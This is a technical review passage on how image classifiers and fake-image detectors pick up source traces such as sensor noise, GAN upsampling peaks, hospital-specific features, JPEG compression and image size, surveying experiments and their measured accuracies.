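Real photographs carry a trace of the camera that took them. Because of small manufacturing imperfections, some pixels on a camera's sensor respond slightly more strongly to light than others. This pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity, differs between individual cameras but stays the same in every picture one camera takes. To measure it, investigators remove the noise from a photograph with a filter and subtract the result from the original. This leaves a noise residual, which contains the sensor pattern, random noise and some image content. Averaging the residuals of many photographs from one camera cancels most of the random noise and image content, and investigators can then compare the average with the residual of a new photograph.

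Processing inside the camera adds traces shared by all cameras of the same model. For example, most sensors record only one colour at each pixel, and the camera interpolates the other two, which creates correlations like those from resizing.

### Fingerprints of GANs

Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, applied the method for sensor noise to generated images. They averaged the residuals of up to 512 images from one GAN and obtained a stable, nearly periodic pattern. They then tested two Nikon cameras and 20 GANs of three architectures, attributing each new image to the source with the closest pattern. They attributed 90.3% of the images correctly, and 90.1% after light JPEG compression of the generated ones. Generated images matched their own GAN's pattern best, but they also matched those of other GANs with the same architecture less closely.

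It remained unclear how much of the fingerprint came from the architecture and how much from the learned weights. In *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018) trained ten copies of one architecture, ProGAN, on the same photographs of faces, varying only the random starting weights. A neural classifier correctly identified the source of 99.14% of test images, choosing among the ten copies and the real photographs. Replacing one of the 100,000 training photographs also produced a distinguishable GAN.

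This result is compatible with the later finding that retraining DAC left its peaks in place. Retraining changes the peaks' heights and other details of the output, and a classifier trained to tell the copies apart can learn these differences. Yu and colleagues also found information about the source in low frequencies, so upsampling peaks were not the only evidence. *Learning to Disentangle GAN Fingerprint for Fake Image Attribution* (2021) warns that classifiers trained this way also pick up image content. After separating the content from the fingerprint, it concludes that architecture dominates the fingerprint.

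The differences between copies were fragile. JPEG compression reduced the classifier's accuracy to 8.8% and added noise reduced it to 9.1%, about the same as random guessing among eleven sources. Further training on altered images raised these figures to 88% and 93%.

### Are spectral discrepancies inherent to generators?

In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) traced frequency patterns in GAN images to upsampling. They averaged the cosine-transform spectra of 10,000 images per source and often found a grid of peaks in the GAN spectra. When they trained StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces and scenes, with three upsampling filters, smoother filters made the grid weaker.

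*Watch your Up-Convolution* (Durall, Keuper and Keuper, 2020) examined how an image's energy is spread across frequencies. In photographs, energy falls steadily towards high frequencies. Transposed convolutions added too much high-frequency energy, while interpolation followed by a convolution left too little. The paper argued that common upsampling methods prevent generators of any architecture from reproducing natural spectra, and proposed penalising deviations from those spectra during training.

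Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, disputed that the high-frequency discrepancy is inherent to convolutional generators. They reasoned that earlier layers work at too low a resolution to produce the highest frequencies directly, so the last upsampling step must be responsible. In 39 experiments, they trained three types of GAN on faces with 13 versions of that step, changing nothing else. All 15 generators that inserted zeros in the last step had the discrepancy. Of the 24 that used nearest-neighbour or bilinear interpolation instead, 22 avoided it, with comparable image quality.

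The change also defeated an existing detector based on high frequencies. The detector caught 68% to nearly 100% of the faces from the zero-insertion versions tested, but fewer than 0.5% of those from the interpolation versions. Chandrasegaran and colleagues also noticed that Durall and colleagues' code combined the training penalty with nearest-neighbour interpolation and three extra convolutions. They found in their own experiments that images from this architecture came close to the natural spectrum without the penalty.

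These counterexamples don't establish a remedy that works for every generator. With StarGAN, which edits existing faces, bilinear interpolation removed the discrepancy but nearest-neighbour interpolation did not. The researchers also judged the spectra by eye and averaged them over all directions, which can hide narrow peaks. A generator's images can therefore have a natural overall balance of frequencies and still contain a grid like the one Frank and colleagues found in StyleGAN images.

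### Diffusion models and newer generators

In a latent diffusion model, the periodic pattern comes mainly from the decoder. Corvi and colleagues compared three such models. The two that enlarged the latent code fourfold had spectral peaks at multiples of 1/4, while the one that enlarged it eightfold had peaks at multiples of 1/8. Training the first two on different data caused only minor differences between them.

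GANs, autoregressive generators and diffusion models that work directly on pixels also left traces. Some newer generators had weaker peaks but usually still showed regular patterns in the autocorrelation, which measures how closely pixels a given distance apart resemble each other. Corvi and colleagues also found that generated images differed from real ones at middle and high frequencies, particularly in diagonal detail.

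Recent systems still commonly leave peaks. Mandelli and colleagues found them in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3, among others. Passing real photographs through Stable Diffusion 3.5's autoencoder also produced peaks, although they were less visible than in fully generated images.

To test whether detectors use the peaks, they then erased the frequencies at multiples of 1/8 or 1/16 from generated images and measured how many fakes five neural detectors still caught. Erasing multiples of 1/16 reduced the share caught by about half for one detector, about a quarter for another, and less than 10% for the other three. The share fell by 97% for a simple detector based only on peaks at those frequencies. Most of the neural detectors must therefore have used other evidence, which could include other generation traces or biases from their training data.

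### Architecture, model or pipeline

The evidence ties each trace to a different part of a file's history:

| Trace | What determines it | What it is tied to |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of upsampling peaks | Strides and sampling rates | Architecture |
| Excess energy at the highest frequencies | Method used in the last upsampling step | Architecture |
| Heights of peaks and finer differences | Learned weights | One trained model |
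| JPEG grid in uncompressed generated images | Compression of the training photographs | One trained model |
| JPEG grid and rounding after saving | Block size and quantisation table | Processing pipeline |
| Correlations from interpolation | Scaling factor and filter | Processing pipeline |
| Sensor noise | Manufacturing imperfections | One camera |

A detector that relies on peak positions may keep working after a developer retrains a generator, and may even work on other generators with the same strides, but it can fail if the developer changes the upsampling layers. A detector that relies on finer differences can fail after retraining alone, which may help explain why *Déjà VAE* found that autoencoder traces are specific to the exact decoder.

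*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the field, notes that early detectors could recognise one production pipeline more reliably than they could tell whether media was synthetic.

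## Recognition models that learn the dataset, the hospital or the renderer

Experiments on photographs and X-rays show that networks often pick up traces of an image's source, even though these should not matter for recognising objects or diagnosing diseases. The most direct way to demonstrate this is to train a network only to identify the source.

### Telling image collections apart

In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced a test called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier on images from 12 research collections, and it identified the right collection far more often than chance. They also found that a model trained to recognise cars in one collection could do well on new images from that collection but poorly on images from another. If each collection were a fair sample of the visual world, a classifier could not tell them apart, and a model trained on one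 would work about as well on the others.

Researchers then built much larger and more varied collections. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the test with three of them. YFCC contains 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, CC has 12 million captioned images from across the internet, and DataComp has a billion from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Liu and He trained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern image classifier, on a million images from each collection. The model classified 84.7% of new images correctly by collection, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

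The result held for other collections and networks. Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections from six, and accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. A network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4% on the original three. Liu and He also tested ImageNetV2, whose makers had tried to copy the procedure behind part of the ImageNet collection. A classifier correctly identified whether an image came from ImageNetV2 or from that part of ImageNet 81.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

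The network learned regularities that new images shared, rather than just memorising which collection each training image came from. Its accuracy on new images rose from 72.4% to 84.7% as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million images per collection. To see what memorisation would look like, Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone, so that there was no real difference between them. With up to 10,000 unaltered images per set, the network learned the training images perfectly but scored about 33% on new ones. With 100,000 per set, it could no longer learn even the training images.

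Those regularities could still have been traces of compression or colour processing. Liu and He tested this by applying the same corruption, such as blur, noise or lower resolution, to every training and test image, and training a new network for each corruption. Accuracy fell but stayed well above chance, so they concluded that the network was using more than low-level traces.

### Content or resizing?

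Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, investigated what else the classifier used to identify which collection an image came from. They converted the images into forms that kept only one kind of information, such as captions, object outlines or average colour, and trained a classifier on each. They also passed the images through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which should weaken differences in compression. Captions alone were enough to identify the collection almost two times in three, so the collections must differ in subject matter. For instance, YFCC has many outdoor scenes with people, and DataComp has many digital graphics.

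Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that most of the original result came from resizing. Networks usually need inputs of a fixed size, here 224 by 224 pixels. Typical image size differs between the collections, so software resizes their images by different amounts, and the interpolation leaves different patterns. Blur and noise may not erase these patterns completely.

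They tested three networks on the same three collections. First, they fed the trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 by 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, the networks assigned 49% to 57% of them to CC. Next, they shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels, then enlarged it to 224, to make the resizing patterns more alike. Finally, they shrank each image to 224 pixels a side, enlarged it to its original size and subtracted the original. Networks trained only on these differences, called residuals, did better than networks trained on the images.

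They also tried to measure differences in content without training a classifier on the collections' names. They described each image with DINOv2, a network trained without labels to give similar descriptions to different crops of the same picture. They then clustered the descriptions into three groups and measured how well these matched the three collections.

| What the classifier or clustering program received | Accuracy | Same study's accuracy on unaltered images | Study |
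|---|---|---|---|
| Images blurred with a radius of 5 | 78.1% | 84.7% | Liu and He |
| Images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels | 68.4% | 84.7% | Liu and He |
| Captions | 63.8–66.1% | 82.0% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Object outlines | 71.0–73.2% | 82.0% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Average colour | 48.5% | 82.0% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Images after an autoencoder round trip | 77.4% | 82.0% | Zeng and colleagues |
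| Images resized in two steps | 68.4–71.6% | 84.2–86.5% | Saleknia and Sabokrou |
| Residuals from resizing | 88.5–89.4% | 84.2–86.5% | Saleknia and Sabokrou |
| DINOv2 descriptions, clustered without labels | 47.0% | 84.2–86.5% | Saleknia and Sabokrou |

Trained classifiers score 51 to 53 percentage points above chance, while clustering scores about 14 points above. Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute the clustering result to content and most of the difference to resizing and other processing traces. But content may account for more of the classifiers' accuracy than clustering shows, because clustering follows the largest differences between images, such as people versus landscapes, and can miss a smaller difference in content that a trained classifier would find. A classifier using captions, which contain no interpolation patterns, scores more than 30 points above chance.

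The residuals can also contain traces of content, because resizing changes an image most along its edges and so can leave the outlines of objects. Networks can identify the collection from outlines alone more than 70% of the time. The meaningless textures are better evidence because they contain no objects. Processing traces and content each seem sufficient for much of the accuracy, and their contributions overlap, so a network can still use one when the other is removed.

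General-purpose image networks also retain processing traces, even when nobody trains them to name a source. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a simple linear classifier on the numbers. With encoders trained to match images to captions, such as CLIP, the classifier was more than 80% accurate at identifying which of six JPEG settings had been applied to ImageNet photographs. It could also identify the camera's manufacturer more often than chance after the researchers had hidden the central 95% of each picture. These traces can raise or lower object recognition accuracy, depending on whether images of the same object were processed in the same way.

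Among the six encoders whose nearest matches the researchers compared, CLIP grouped images by type of camera most strongly. On average, 70% of the ten images it placed closest to a given photograph came from the same type of camera (smartphone or other). The figure was 54.1% for DINOv2, which supports using it in the clustering test. But DINOv2 still retains some traces. In Saleknia and Sabokrou's experiments, a linear classifier on its descriptions correctly distinguished DataComp images from artificially sharpened, enlarged copies 76.6% of the time.

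### Blank patches that identify the class

Even a single dataset can be confounded, for example if its makers photographed each class in a separate session. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which Dhar and Shamir cut a 20-by-20-pixel patch from the top left corner of every image. The patches looked blank and showed no part of the subject. A network trained on patches from Yale Faces B, a face-recognition dataset, still identified the person 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.6% for guessing.

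The same test on Kvasir, a collection of endoscopy images, gave 30.8% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. This effect is much weaker, and a network trained on whole images might not depend on it. But it shows that a region of a medical image with no visible medical content can carry information about the image's label.

### Hospitals and scanners

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's images came mostly from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and its labels also counted cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only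 as a possibility.

A neural network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital reached 0.861 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test. The rule worked because about 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH.

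The combined score was therefore misleading even for the hospitals the network was trained on. The network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 at the NIH alone. Its score in Indiana was no worse than these, although that estimate is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. Most of the apparent drop came from an internal test that rewarded the network for recognising the hospital.

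Zech and colleagues then varied how well a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
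| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network trained on balanced data had the lowest internal score and the highest score in Indiana. Since the groups differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals, this is strong evidence that the networks trained on unbalanced data used the hospital as a shortcut.

A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, which differs between hospitals. But on average, 36 of the 49 regions into which the network divided an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the markers would not have solved the problem.

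Training on a single hospital's images would not prevent this either. Another network identified without error whether portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from inpatient wards or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so recognizing the scanner could help a network predict it.

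### COVID-19 and the limits of external tests

The first public COVID-19 datasets made the problem worse, because positive and negative images often came from entirely different places. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) reproduced one such design, using 408 positive X-rays from a collection built from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The trained network did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

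Making the sources more similar didn't solve the problem. A network trained on positive and negative images from Valencia also scored well on test images from its own dataset and poorly on the first dataset. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, in different years. Simpler networks had the same weakness. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so mismatched labels could not explain it.

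To identify the cues, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This divided the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive image and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size usually had much smaller effects. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These factors come from individual images and are not averages. The researchers also found that networks could learn real signs of disease in the lungs, but concluded that these signs accounted for a minority of the performance.

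Testing at another hospital cannot catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam equally well at new hospitals. If such features correlate with the disease at both the original and the new hospital, a network can rely on them and still pass the external test.

A classifier can use chest drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax, in which air around a lung makes it collapse. Doctors insert drains to treat the condition, so a drain on an X-ray suggests that the patient has already been diagnosed. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), a pneumothorax classifier reached an AUC of 0.85 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. Drains accompany the condition at every hospital, so the shortcut can still work at a new hospital, but it fails on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

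More recent results are mixed. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies published between 2022 and 2025, several of which found only a small drop in performance at new sites. The AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.90 for a chest CT system and from 0.95 to 0.91 for a prostate cancer system. For COVID-19 on chest X-rays, *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on internal data and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside datasets. These scores are lower than the near-perfect ones that made early COVID-19 systems look ready for use, but they drop much less on outside data.

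*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 X-ray datasets by training networks to separate positive from negative images using only particular properties. The networks could predict the label from sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in the three datasets assembled by medical professionals. Careful data collection may be part of the reason for this difference, though the results rule out only the shortcuts tested.

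*Mask of Truth* covered different regions of medical images and measured how well classifiers still performed. It found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but none in eye photographs used to detect glaucoma. The researchers caution that a network can rely on the wrong feature even within the region a doctor would examine.

### Rendered and generated training images

Developers sometimes train classifiers on computer-generated images because they can produce as many as they need and already know the correct labels. If most images of one class are rendered and the other images are photographs, the look of the rendering predicts the label. Erukude and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of ordinary objects, where every fruit picture had been given a white background. The researchers left the fruit out of their experiments because a classifier could have identified it from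 the background alone.

When every training image is rendered, the style no longer separates the classes, but a network may still learn textures or lighting effects that don't occur in photographs. A common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the appearance of the rendered scenes so widely that no single look is reliable. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network only on simulated images to locate small objects on a table. They randomised the colours, textures, lighting and camera position, and did not try to make the images realistic. The network then located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

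*Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to detecting cars in street photographs. Training on randomised scenes gave results competitive with training on a much more realistic virtual copy of the streets. Further training on real photographs gave better results than training on those photographs alone. Both studies show that networks trained on varied renderings can transfer to camera images, but neither isolates which features of a renderer a network would have learned without that variation.

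AI-generated images can also carry traces of the dataset their generator was trained on. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model on each of their three collections, then trained a classifier to identify which model had produced an image. It was right 77.6% of the time, close to the 82.0% for the original images. A developer who used a different generator for each class could therefore reproduce a confounded dataset without using any original images.

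Generating all the images with one model removes some of these differences. When Zeng and colleagues used a single text-to-image model to turn captions from all three collections into pictures, accuracy fell to 58.1%. The remaining differences came at least partly from the content of the captions.

Adding generated images to the training data can also improve performance at new hospitals. One study in the radiology review added images from a GAN when training a system to find multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. The system's AUC on outside data was 0.933, compared with 0.836 without the generated images.

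### Texture or shape

Experiments on texture and shape test more generally whether image classifiers prefer fine surface detail, even when nothing in the dataset is confounded. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet, chose it about 22% of the time.

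The preference depended on the training data. The researchers repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape about 81% of the time. The repainting applies the principle of domain randomisation to photographs.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion that convolutional networks are biased towards texture. They object that forcing a choice between conflicting cues doesn't measure how much a network depends on each one. They suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured how much accuracy fell. By this measure, convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning small outlines and edges, and were not inherently biased towards texture. Networks for medical images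 depended more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture.

Both results can be correct because the two experiments measure different things. A network may follow texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still lose more accuracy when local shape disappears. The 2019 measurements still show a large difference between people and standard networks, but they don't support the claim that convolutional networks are texture detectors by nature. Şirin and colleagues found that networks neglected useful texture in favour of shading, which also counts against a universal preference for texture.

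Both accounts are compatible with heavy reliance on local detail, and the experiments on image collections also suggest it. When Zeng and colleagues cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and shuffled the squares, a classifier trained on the shuffled images identified the collection almost as accurately as before. Shuffling individual pixels reduced accuracy to 52.2%. A network that can identify a source from such small regions doesn't need to recognise the objects in the picture, and many compression and resizing traces are present at that scale.

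## Fake-image detectors that learn compression and image size

Datasets for training fake-image detectors combine a photograph collection with images from one or more generators. Often, the photographs are JPEGs of varying sizes, while the generated images are PNGs in a few fixed sizes.

In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) compared six datasets used in detection research. All six stored the generated images as PNGs, and five stored the photographs as JPEGs. The sixth stored its photographs as PNGs, but most had been converted from JPEGs, and conversion keeps the marks of compression. The generated images came in one to four sizes per dataset. Four datasets kept the photographs in their varied original sizes, and the other two resized them to match the generated images, which can leave traces of resizing.

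Grommelt and colleagues examined GenImage, which pairs ImageNet photographs with images from eight generators. BigGAN's images are 128 pixels a side. Those from ADM, GLIDE and VQDM are 256, those from Wukong and two versions of Stable Diffusion are 512, and Midjourney's are 1,024. Researchers use GenImage for cross-generator tests, in which they train a detector on one generator's output and test it on another's. The study's ResNet-50 detectors were nearly perfect on the generator they had trained on and poor on most others. They tended to transfer better between generators with similar image sizes.

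### Compressing fakes, then photographs

Most ImageNet photographs are JPEGs of about quality 96, on a scale where 100 loses the least detail, while GenImage's fakes are uncompressed. When Grommelt and colleagues compressed the test images, the detectors' accuracy fell sharply, even at quality 95. Recall, the share of fakes that the detectors flag, dropped steeply, but precision, the share of flagged images that really are fake, stayed close to 100%. The detectors were therefore accepting compressed fakes as photographs, but seldom flagging real photographs as fake.

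This result may have occurred because the detectors learned to treat JPEG compression as a sign that an image is real, or because compression erased the generator's marks. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers compressed real photographs, which contain no such marks. They took 1,024-by-1,024-pixel photographs of faces from the FFHQ collection, stored as PNGs, and gave them to the detector trained on Midjourney's images.

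| Format of the photographs | Share classified as real |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.45% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.84% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.93% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 99.99% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

The detector flagged about one in five of the PNG photographs as fake, but only one in twenty after light compression. The faces and their size were the same, so compression alone made the detector more likely to classify the photographs as real. The test covers one detector and one kind of photograph. It also does not show whether the detector was responding to signs of JPEG or whether compression had removed fine detail that the detector had mistaken for a generator's marks.

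### Testing for image size

As with the large image collections, resizing to 224 by 224 pixels leaves traces that can reveal an image's original size. An image from GLIDE shrinks only slightly, from 256 pixels a side, while a typical ImageNet photograph shrinks by about half. Cropping doesn't remove the problem, because a fixed-size crop covers a larger share of a small image, so objects appear at a different scale.

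To test for this, Grommelt and colleagues first had to remove the compression cue, because the original detectors used it to recognise nearly all photographs. They trained new detectors on photographs and fakes with the same JPEG quality, then measured how accurately these detectors classified unseen photographs of different sizes.

| Generator used in training | Size of its images | Photographs the detector found hardest |
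|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 128 pixels | Very small ones, with a side of 100 to 150 pixels |
| ADM | 256 pixels | Those of similar or slightly larger size |
| Midjourney | 1,024 pixels | Large ones |
| Stable Diffusion | 512 pixels | No clear trend |

The first three detectors did worst on photographs closest in size to their training fakes, so they were using size to some extent. The Stable Diffusion detector could not have relied on size alone, because most ImageNet photographs are also about 500 pixels a side. It may still have used size to recognise unusually small or large photographs. Some size groups contained very few images, so only the overall trends are informative.

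### Retraining without the two differences

Equal compression in training made the detectors less sensitive to JPEG. The table gives average accuracy over all combinations of training and test generator.

| Compression of the test images | Original training data | Photographs and fakes at quality 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality 95 | 53.91% | 67.17% |
| Quality 80 | 50.62% | 59.37% |
| Quality 60 | 50.58% | 55.07% |

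The new detectors were still little better than guessing at quality 60, probably because compression had destroyed much of the evidence.

The researchers then matched image size as well. They kept only photographs with sides of 450 to 550 pixels and images from the three generators that produce 512-pixel output. They also balanced the numbers of real and fake images in each ImageNet category and cropped every training image to 450 pixels before shrinking it. Training on this data raised average cross-generator accuracy from 71.68% to 82.74% for ResNet-50 and from 74.09% to 85.83% for Swin-T, a transformer, even though the training set had shrunk from about 320,000 images to 75,000.

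Accuracy fell in one case, by about 7 points, when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion were tested on Wukong. The two generators' images are the same size, so some of the detectors' earlier success on Wukong had probably come from image size.

These 2024 results show that the original GenImage scores were a poor measure of how well a detector recognised generation traces. Equalising compression alone improved transfer between generators only slightly. The second step changed size, category balance and cropping together, so the results don't show how much each of those changes contributed to the gain.

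Even the slight improvement surprised the researchers, because every GenImage subset has the same difference in format, which should have helped a biased detector transfer between subsets. They suggest that removing the difference made the detectors learn generation traces that survive other changes, such as resizing. Another possible explanation is that some diffusion models reproduce the JPEG grid in their training photographs. A biased detector might then learn to tell real compression from one generator's version of it, which would not help with other generators.

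A detector could still learn other differences, such as those between LAION, the web collection Stable Diffusion learned from, and ImageNet, the source of GenImage's photographs. Grommelt and colleagues also tested only general-purpose networks. They suggested examining DIRE, a specialised detector from 2023, in the same way. DIRE has a diffusion model reconstruct an image, then uses the difference between the original and the reconstruction to judge whether the image is fake. *RA-Det* (2026) argues that format and size differences largely explain DIRE's high scores, and reports that its performance drops substantially without the format differences.

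### Format differences in 2026

Some researchers now routinely correct for the problem. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) describes it as established practice to compress all of GenImage's fakes at JPEG quality 96. But *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still describes training photographs as mostly JPEGs and generated training images as mostly PNGs.

*A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) used JPEG photographs and PNG fakes in its main experiments, as DIRE's original setup did. The researchers then retrained their detector on PNGs only, and it performed consistently well on PNGs and on JPEGs of quality 95 and 75. The detector therefore doesn't need a difference in file format to work. However, this test would not reveal whether the detector relied on traces of any compression applied before the photographs were converted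 to PNG, and it did not address image size.

Re-encoding can also introduce a new cue. The dataset in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) had photographs in WebP, another compressed format, and fakes in JPEG. Converting the fakes to WebP reduced the difference but didn't remove it, because the fakes kept traces of their original JPEG grid. If the researchers had then saved everything as JPEG, the new grid would have lined up with the old one only in the fakes. They avoided this by shifting every image by a random 0 to 7 pixels before encoding it.

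Image size and compression can affect even a detector that has never trained on labelled fakes. Xu and colleagues used a vision-language model, a network that represents pictures and sentences as comparable lists of numbers. They subtracted its representation of "a real image" from that of "an AI-generated image" and scored pictures by how far they lay in the resulting direction. They saved the same 80 real photographs in 133 combinations of size and compression. The average score for a combination typically differed from the reference version's average by 0.91 standard deviations.

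### When compression seems to help

Methods like this one are called training-free because they use existing networks without training them on labelled real and fake images. They cannot learn a shortcut from a detection dataset, but they can still seem to improve when images are compressed. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* found this with GenImage, using 800 photographs and 700 fakes.

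One method it audited passes each image through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and uses a second network, either AlexNet or VGG-16, to measure how much the image changes. Generated images should change less. The auditors tested the method on the images as stored, then again after re-encoding them all at quality 95.

| Network and image preparation | AUC without further compression | AUC at quality 70 | AUC at quality 50 |
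|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as stored | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.762 |
| AlexNet, re-encoded first | 0.749 | 0.753 | 0.760 |
| VGG-16, as stored | 0.825 | 0.794 | 0.776 |
| VGG-16, re-encoded first | 0.835 | 0.790 | 0.775 |

The apparent benefit occurred only with AlexNet. BigGAN accounted for most of what remained after re-encoding, and its AUC rose from 0.879 to 0.979 at quality 50.

These figures come from images resized to 512 pixels. When the auditors cropped images at their original size instead, the AlexNet version also got steadily worse with compression. Resizing had the largest effect on BigGAN's small images, where it raised the VGG-16 version's AUC from 0.528 to 0.911. On Midjourney's large images, it lowered the AUC from 0.989 to 0.834.

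The audit showed that the difference in format had made the method look more robust to compression than it was. Re-encoding changed the AUC on otherwise uncompressed images by only about 0.01, so the auditors could not attribute the method's overall performance to format. The images' histories still differed after re-encoding, because the photographs had gone through JPEG twice and the fakes once. The audit used 100 fakes per generator and tested no kind of image damage other than compression.

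### Faces with two quantisation tables

Half the face images in *Fusion Under Component Failure* were photographs from FFHQ, and half were fakes from StyleGAN. All were JPEGs of the same size, but the two classes had different quantisation tables. The table's entries added up to 1,483 for the photographs and 375 for the fakes, so the photographs were more heavily compressed. The researchers discovered this only when they checked 250 images per class after a reviewer asked.

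The detector that reached an AUC of 0.9961 was a version of AIDE. It analyses fine noise in the pixels, which compression alters, so it could detect compression without reading file headers. Its training fakes came from ProGAN, so it may equally have recognised traces that ProGAN and StyleGAN share.

On the 80 screenshots in the second test set, the same detector's AUC was 0.4563 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.59). It may have lost a compression cue. To help check this, the researchers suggest re-encoding both halves of the face set identically and scoring them again, but they had not run this test. If the score stayed high, that would count against the compression explanation. A lower score would be harder to interpret, because re-encoding can also damage the traces a generator leaves.

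### A benchmark that image width can solve

A confounded benchmark may inflate a detector's score only slightly. *Déjà VAE* examined Chameleon, a set of real and generated images from the web. All 14,863 real images are 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 fakes is. Labeling every image of any other width as fake therefore catches 99.99% of the fakes with no false alarms. The real images may be fixed-width previews, although the researcher could not confirm this.

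To measure how much detectors benefited from differences in image size, the researcher cropped and resized the fakes to the dimensions of real images and saved them as JPEGs. This processing could itself make fakes harder to detect, so the researcher also resized and compressed a control set in the same way but kept its original proportions. With the false-alarm rate set to 5%, the detector SimLBR caught 84.0% of the original fakes and 75.8% of the size-matched ones. Of this 8.2-point drop, processing accounted for 5.8 points and removing the size cue accounted for only 2.4.

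SimLBR was not trained on Chameleon and shrinks every image to a fixed square, so it could make little use of image width. A detector trained on images collected the same way as Chameleon's could rely on width much more.

The method used to match image sizes can also change which detector scores higher. Synthbuster, another benchmark, contains camera photographs much larger than most of its fakes. When the researcher shrank the photographs to the fakes' sizes, a detector trained only on photographs and their autoencoder copies beat SimLBR by 4.4 points. When he cropped them instead, the same detector lost to SimLBR by 9.7 points. Both methods change more than image size, because shrinking alters fine detail and cropping leaves only a small part of the scene.

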